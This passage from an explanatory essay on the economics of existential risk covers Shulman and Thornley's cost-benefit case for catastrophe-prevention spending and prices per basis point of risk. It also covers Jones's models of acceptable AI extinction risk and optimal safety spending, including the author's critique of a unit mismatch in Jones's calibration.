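The argument's weak point is the assumed size of the risk reduction. To defend the figure of 0.1 points, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This restates the assumption without giving evidence for it. A cut of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk, and the 0.5 points they think more likely would remove over a quarter. On the cautious valuation, the package breaks even at 0.06 points, so the first row fails if the true effect is half the assumed 0.1 points.

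The parts of the package also differ greatly in size and justification. Pandemic defenses take 94% of the money and can be justified without pricing extinction. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad strikes about once a century, lowering its yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. The case for spending $10 billion on AI does depend on the catastrophe calculation. At $646 billion per 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000.

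Some longtermists who read the chapter objected that if a package barely passes a cost-benefit test as a whole, its least effective parts probably fail, and a government should fund only the rest. Thornley agreed that a fuller analysis would have to look at each part, but replied that the assumptions were deliberately harsh and that every part would plausibly pass on reasonable ones. The chapter now includes the higher ratios for this reason. Martin and Pindyck's objection to pricing projects separately matters little here, because $40 billion a year is only about 0.2% of US output, too little to change marginal utility much.

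### Altruistic willingness to pay

Some projects would do little for living people but a great deal for the long-term future. The main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. It would save too few living people to pass a standard cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would instead justify funding it by "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, in this case to future generations.

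They take the idea from Sunstein and Eric Posner, a legal scholar and Richard Posner's son. Sunstein and Posner argued in 2017 that people lose wellbeing when others violate their moral commitments, and that agencies should count this loss. The US Department of Justice has already done something similar. It considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do when it analyzed a rule on building access.

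One standard objection is double counting. If people care about the costs to others as well as the benefits, counting only the benefits makes everyone pay too much. Shulman and Thornley answer that future people will not share the cost of a refuge built today, so they have no costs to subtract from their benefits.

If each American would give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion, which Shulman and Thornley say is enough to build extensive refuges. That is about 4% of the yearly cost of the main package. The $5 is hypothetical, and the surveys they cite measure opinions, not payments. In a 2019 study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better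 than life today. This suggests that longtermists could persuade people to give more, which is the role Shulman and Thornley give them.

Under this rule, future people count only as much as living people care about them. Some longtermists objected that elected leaders may also act on ideals the public does not yet share, as they did in ending slavery, and that speaking for future generations is not undemocratic. Thornley agreed that longtermists should speak for future generations, but he thinks it is wrong for a government to spend more than citizens would pay by both a large factor and a large absolute amount.

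The same critics denied that longtermism demands too much. A longtermist can accept limits on the sacrifices a government may demand, and can take account of what voters will tolerate. Ord suggested that the world might eventually spend 1% of its output on these risks, which is more than the American package but hardly ruinous. Thornley answered that a government can use cost-benefit analysis to work out how much a project must lower the risk per $1 billion to deserve funding, but cannot get that figure from moderate versions of longtermism. That is an advantage for an agency choosing between projects, although the precision is partly illusory when nobody knows how much any of them lowers the risk.

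Critics also doubted that cost-benefit analysis would persuade anyone outside the civil service, since voters and politicians tend to find it boring or repellent. Thornley replied that the analysis is meant as a rule for deciding which projects to fund, and that campaigners may use any argument that gets those projects funded, including longtermist ones.

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists would lose little by accepting this rule, because the most effective projects already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later projects add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and the Nucleic Acid Observatory would halve the second. Either project alone removes half a percentage point, but whichever comes second removes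 only a quarter of a point. The example shows why returns diminish, but not how quickly. If much of the remaining risk is expensive to remove, a longtermist would still give up a lot by funding only the projects that pass the cost-benefit test.

### Dollars per basis point

Pricing one basis point of extinction risk makes all these valuations comparable. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses a round figure of $10 million per life. At that value, the lives of 335 million Americans are worth $3.35 quadrillion, so one basis point is worth $335 billion. Posner's $600 trillion gives $60 billion. Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation gives about $65 billion. This is below $335 billion because the calculation uses a lower VSL, assumes that four in nine people survive and discounts the benefit over ten years.

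People who give money away quote far lower prices. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off...?*, Linch Zhang asked in 2021 what effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited money, should pay to reduce the risk by one basis point. Zhang was comfortable with about $100 million, would pay $300 million for an urgent grant, and leaned against paying $1 billion. Zach Stein-Perlman first thought of $50 million for well-directed grants, but lowered it to $25 million after considering whether he would take that much from existing work. Others answered $154 million and $1 billion.

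In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere (2026) published two further thresholds that he had worked out some years earlier. He calculated the lower one by dividing the money available to reduce existential risk, $3 billion to $15 billion, by the total risk, which he put at 7% to 30%. If that money could eliminate all of the risk, each basis point would cost about $5.4 million, so funders should eagerly fund anything cheaper. He based the upper one on the largest project that humanity could realistically organize, employing 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years. That comes to about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything that costs more.

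| Figure | What it measures | Per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, lower threshold | Available funds spread over the whole risk | $5.4 million |
| Zhang | What funders should pay | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Sempere, upper threshold | Most that humanity could organize itself to spend | $3 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, package | Cost, if it lowers the risk by 0.5 or 0.1 points | $8 billion or $40 billion |
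| Posner | Value of 12 billion lives at $50,000 | $60 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious case | Value to Americans | $65 billion |
| 335 million Americans at $10 million | Value to Americans | $335 billion |
| Bostrom's 10^16 lives at $4,000 | Value to everyone who might live | $4 quadrillion |

The price each of these funders will pay depends on its budget and its next best grant, so the low prices do not mean that the funders value humanity less than the Department of Transportation does. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion and can buy basis points of risk reduction for $100 million each. It should refuse to pay $1 billion for one, even if it thinks each is worth $335 billion, because the same money would buy ten. Sempere compares this to headphones, which he values at $6,000 or more but can buy for less than $500. A VSL figure gives the value of a reduction in risk, which is the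 most a government should pay for it when there is no cheaper way to get the same reduction.

This explains how a government could be right to fund Shulman and Thornley's package while Sempere would reject it. On the cautious assumptions, the package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, well below the VSL. Counting the roughly 5 million lives it would save worldwide lowers the cost to $80,000 each, but that is still 20 times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. The package also lowers the risk of a global catastrophe, which many people might survive, so reducing extinction risk alone by a basis point would cost more.

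The funders' prices are weak evidence of what a basis point costs. Zhang worked backwards from a single unnamed project that funders had come to favor. In 2022 Zhang warned that the estimates were "very not robust", that the true cost was more likely higher than lower, and that other people might rely too heavily on the estimates. SoGive quoted this warning and then proposed $1 billion, the median of the forum's answers, as its own tentative threshold.

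### American lives or everyone's

The values in these comparisons depend mostly on whose lives count. One basis point of extinction risk is 33,500 expected deaths in the United States and about 820,000 worldwide. At $10 million per life, preventing those deaths is worth $335 billion if only Americans count and $8.2 trillion if everyone does. At the worldwide average of $1.5 million that Wiener suggested in 2005, the global total is about $1.2 trillion. That average is lower because people in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety, so choosing between $10 million and $1.5 million is partly a moral decision about whether a dollar counts the same for everyone.

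Shulman and Thornley count only Americans in their main calculation, but they think there is a good case for including foreigners, as the Biden administration did when it estimated the harm from carbon emissions. At $1.5 million per life, including everyone would raise the benefit of their package from $646 billion to about $3.8 trillion.

The package can fail a cost-benefit test in a smaller country that counts only its own citizens' lives. Britain has about a fifth of the US population and uses a VSL of roughly £2 million. If it paid for the whole package alone, it would save British lives worth about £73 billion before discounting, far less than the cost. On the cautious assumptions, even the United States should not pay $1 trillion alone for a 0.1-point reduction in risk, although a group of countries that shared the cost would gain from it.

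Shulman and Thornley therefore want countries to share costs. Thornley pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which was worthwhile for the United States alone and more so once other countries joined. Critics answered that such agreements are hard to reach even when every country would benefit, and that the more Shulman and Thornley's case relies on them, the weaker their claim that governments don't need longtermist reasons.

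## Jones: how much AI risk to accept, and how much to spend against it (2024 to 2025)

Shulman and Thornley asked how much a government should pay to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI and other dangers. Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford, first asked whether to use advanced AI at all. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), he supposed that AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone, and calculated the largest risk of extinction that the extra growth could justify. In his second paper, from 2025, he assumed that society will develop AI and asked how much to spend on making it safer.

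### The break-even risk

Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive in each future year, giving later years less weight. He sets the utility of death at zero and, as he and Robert Hall had done in 2007, adds a constant, ū, to the utility function that Martin and Pindyck used:

u(C) = ū + C^(1−η) ÷ (1 − η)

The VSL determines the constant ū. For someone with 40 years left, a VSL of $10 million comes to $250,000 a year, about six times average US consumption. If consumption today is 1 and relative risk aversion (η) is 2, ū must be 7, so that u(1) = 7 − 1 = 6. Utility then never rises above 7, however rich people become.

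Let δ be the one-time probability that AI kills everyone. Using AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it, so the break-even risk is

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and discounts the future by another 1% a year after allowing for births. A constant utility of 7 is then worth 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350 in total. Actual utility falls short of 7 by 1/C, a gap that closes faster when consumption grows faster:

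Without AI: 350 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

With AI: 350 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

δ* = 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 = 4.9%

Even if AI immediately made consumption infinite, welfare would rise only to 350 and the break-even risk only to 7.1%. The table shows Jones's results for other levels of risk aversion and for an AI that also halves the death rate.

| Risk aversion (η) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
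|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When η is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists usually assume that η is above 1.

He gets a similar pattern from a simpler model in which society chooses how many years to run the AI. It should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, that ratio is 10, and the value starts at 6. At η = 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold before the value reaches 10. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. At η = 2, consumption has to rise only 57%, which takes four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.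 If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, below the starting value of 6, so society should never turn the AI on. People in poorer countries would accept more risk, because they gain more from extra consumption and a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to them.

### Why longer lives justify more risk

Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. At η = 2, this raises the break-even risk from 4.9% to 29%. Even if AI brought no extra growth, the longer lives would justify a risk of about 26%. Extra consumption can only raise utility from today's level to a ceiling slightly above it, while each extra year of life adds almost a full year's utility. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units", since people who die of cancer and people killed by AI both lose the rest of their lives.

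Like Martin and Pindyck's model, this one gives no extra weight to everyone dying together, though Jones acknowledges that many people would. He also holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality means a larger population, and the model counts the extra people as a benefit.

Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the break-even risk in the model, depending on how AI affects mortality. With infinite consumption and η = 2, a lower discount rate reduces the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. The 91% figure is fragile because, after allowing for births and deaths, Jones discounts the future at 0.05% a year with AI and 0.55% without it, so a constant stream of utility counts for 11 times as much with AI.

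### Pausing first

Jones's planner must use AI now or never, although waiting might make it safer. Tom Houlden added the option to wait in a forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024). He first let the economy grow by 2% a year when the AI is off. With 10% growth under AI, a 1% yearly risk and η close to 1, this change reduces the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, because society gains less from AI if the economy would grow anyway.

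Houlden then considered a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI raises growth to 30%. The pause delays the benefits, and it reduces welfare in most of the cases, by up to about 0.4%. It raises welfare only when η is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27%.

If each year of waiting lowers the risk by a further 10%, a five-year pause reduces it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. Houlden found that long pauses were worthwhile only under fairly narrow conditions, but reported in August 2025 that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was best. All these results assume that safety improves during a pause, which Houlden thinks would also require investment in safety research.

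### From Covid to a spending rule

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* examines that investment. Jones starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back economic activity in response, at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP. If the risk from AI is at least as large, he argues, spending a similar amount to reduce it could be worthwhile.

Jones concedes that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount, and that the pandemic was short. Its length matters for the size of the budget, because scaling the Covid response up to a 1% risk gives about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year if society spreads the spending over ten years.

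The VSL gives a larger figure. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over two decades, that is more than 5% of GDP a year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and Jones also needs to know how much of it spending would remove.

In his model, a person divides income between consumption, c, and mitigation spending, x. The best x is the one at which the last dollar costs as much utility as it gains by making survival more likely. This condition can be written as

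x ÷ c = a × δ × (V ÷ c)

Here a is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the dollar value of the life at stake. Multiplying both sides by c gives x = a × δ × V, the rule that Parson used to correct Posner. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for a, 1% for δ and 180 for V ÷ c, since $10 million is about 180 times average yearly consumption of $56,000. Their product is 1.8%, which he interprets as a share of GDP to spend each year.

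For a fuller answer, he lets a vary with spending. His baseline assumptions are:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years if society spends nothing.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.
- People value only their own lives, at $10 million each before adjusting for age and discounting, and η is 2.

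The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the figure falls to 5.9%. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about a future population the same size as the present one. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. In 65%, it was best to spend at least 1%.

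### A mismatch of units

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, or about $88,000 a person, since the model treats all income as consumption. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 a person at $10 million per life.

Jones appears to measure spending in ten-year units and the value of life in one-year units. He sets income over the whole ten-year period to 1, and confirms in a footnote that one year's GDP is 0.1. But he enters the value of life as 180, the number of years of consumption that $10 million would buy. In ten-year units, it should be 18.

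The same problem appears in the approximation Jones uses to explain the result. He values the removable risk at 60% of a year's GDP, subtracts 20% to allow for the limited effect of spending, and gets 40% of GDP a year. The 20%, however, is a share of ten years' GDP. Measured on that basis, the 60% becomes 6%, so the answer is negative and the best policy is to spend nothing.

The full equation gives the same verdict. With Jones's inputs, it is

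e^(6.93x) = 6.93 × (removable risk) × (value of life) × (1 − x)²

where x is the share of income spent. The removable risk is 0.5%. The value of life is 122 after Jones's adjustments for age and discounting, and the solution is 15.8%. In ten-year units the value of life is 12.2. The right-hand side is then only 0.42 when x is zero, which means that the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety. The last column below is not Jones's. It comes from solving his equation again with only the units changed.

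| Risk if society spends nothing | Best yearly spending, Jones's units | Best yearly spending, matched units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With matched units, spending is justified only when the risk reaches about 2.4%, and more than four fifths of Jones's simulated cases would justify none. At a 1% risk, his argument that the interests of living people alone justify large budgets no longer holds on the baseline assumptions. Also counting his equal-sized future population would justify spending about 4.9% of GDP a year.

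Neither economist whose comments on the paper appear below raised the problem. Jones kept the original calibration in his August 2025 slides, and in the abstract of his published chapter (2025) he still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

### How large the risk is, and what money can buy

Correcting the units makes the assumed risk much more important. Jones cites a survey by Grace and colleagues (2024) of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With those figures, the budgets would return to 8% to 16% of GDP. But the survey questions covered AI's effects eventually or over a century, while the model uses the risk over about a decade. The questions also included permanent human disempowerment, not only extinction.

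Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raises other doubts about the survey in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* A question's framing can influence the answers, and people tend to judge small probabilities badly. He quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that the survey focused on how much to worry and not on careful analysis of the risks.

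The effectiveness of spending is even less certain. In his July 2025 slides, Jones lists it as an open question, along with how much society already spends. His baseline implies that the first basis point of risk reduction costs about $540 billion, more than the $335 billion it is worth to Americans at $10 million per life. Shulman and Thornley's package would reduce the risk of global catastrophe, not only extinction, at a cost of $8 billion to $40 billion per basis point. If early spending on AI safety were anywhere near as effective, some of it would be worthwhile even at a 1% risk.

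In Jones's equation, his guess about what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve also fixes what the first dollar achieves, so the equation cannot represent a few cheap measures followed by expensive ones. His rougher calculation, with *a* fixed at 0.01, makes the first dollars far more effective. With matched units, it gives total spending of $1,000 a person, or about $34 billion a year for ten years. The same 1% risk can therefore justify spending nothing or tens of billions of dollars a year, depending on an assumption for which there is almost no evidence.

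Lashkari also questions whether safety spending is separate from the decision to slow AI down, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies develop the technology. If the two are linked, the cost includes lost growth as well as the safety budget. For scale, he puts all AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, and spending on climate mitigation and prevention at 0.6% to 1.2%.

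In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider together how much AI risk to accept and how much to spend against it. They compare scenarios ranging from extinction to extreme abundance, weighing each by its probability and its effect on welfare. They too conclude that even a small chance of extinction justifies large investments in safety, and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop the technology. They state their choice of scenarios explicitly, but the probabilities are still matters of judgment.

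### Would governments pay?

The Yale economist Judith Chevalier doubts that governments value extinction risk as Jones does. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion on asteroid defense over about a decade and halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that saves about 4,100 American lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each, while Jones values a life at $7.5 million after adjusting for age.

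The estimate counts an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. Leaving those strikes out raises the cost to about $1.2 million per life. A low price also doesn't prove that the government places a low value on lives, since it may have been willing to pay more. Chevalier's inference holds only if the government could have bought more safety at the same price, and she notes that this may be false.

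She also points out that people who stayed home during the pandemic protected themselves first, whereas a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Other countries could leave the United States to pay, or speed up their own AI development if the United States slowed down. By September 2025, she writes, the US government had kept its planned 2026 budget for asteroid defense while cutting spending on AI risk.

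Jones has continued to argue for a large increase in spending. In a January 2026 interview with Gilson (2026), he said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and put it at no less than 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He compared AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because slowing down alone would not make it safe. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), slides from February, he called a smaller sum, $100 billion, "easy to justify" and suggested taxing AI chips to subsidize safety work. At $10 million per American life, $100 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 1 in 33,500. On Jones's baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by only about 1 in 54,000.
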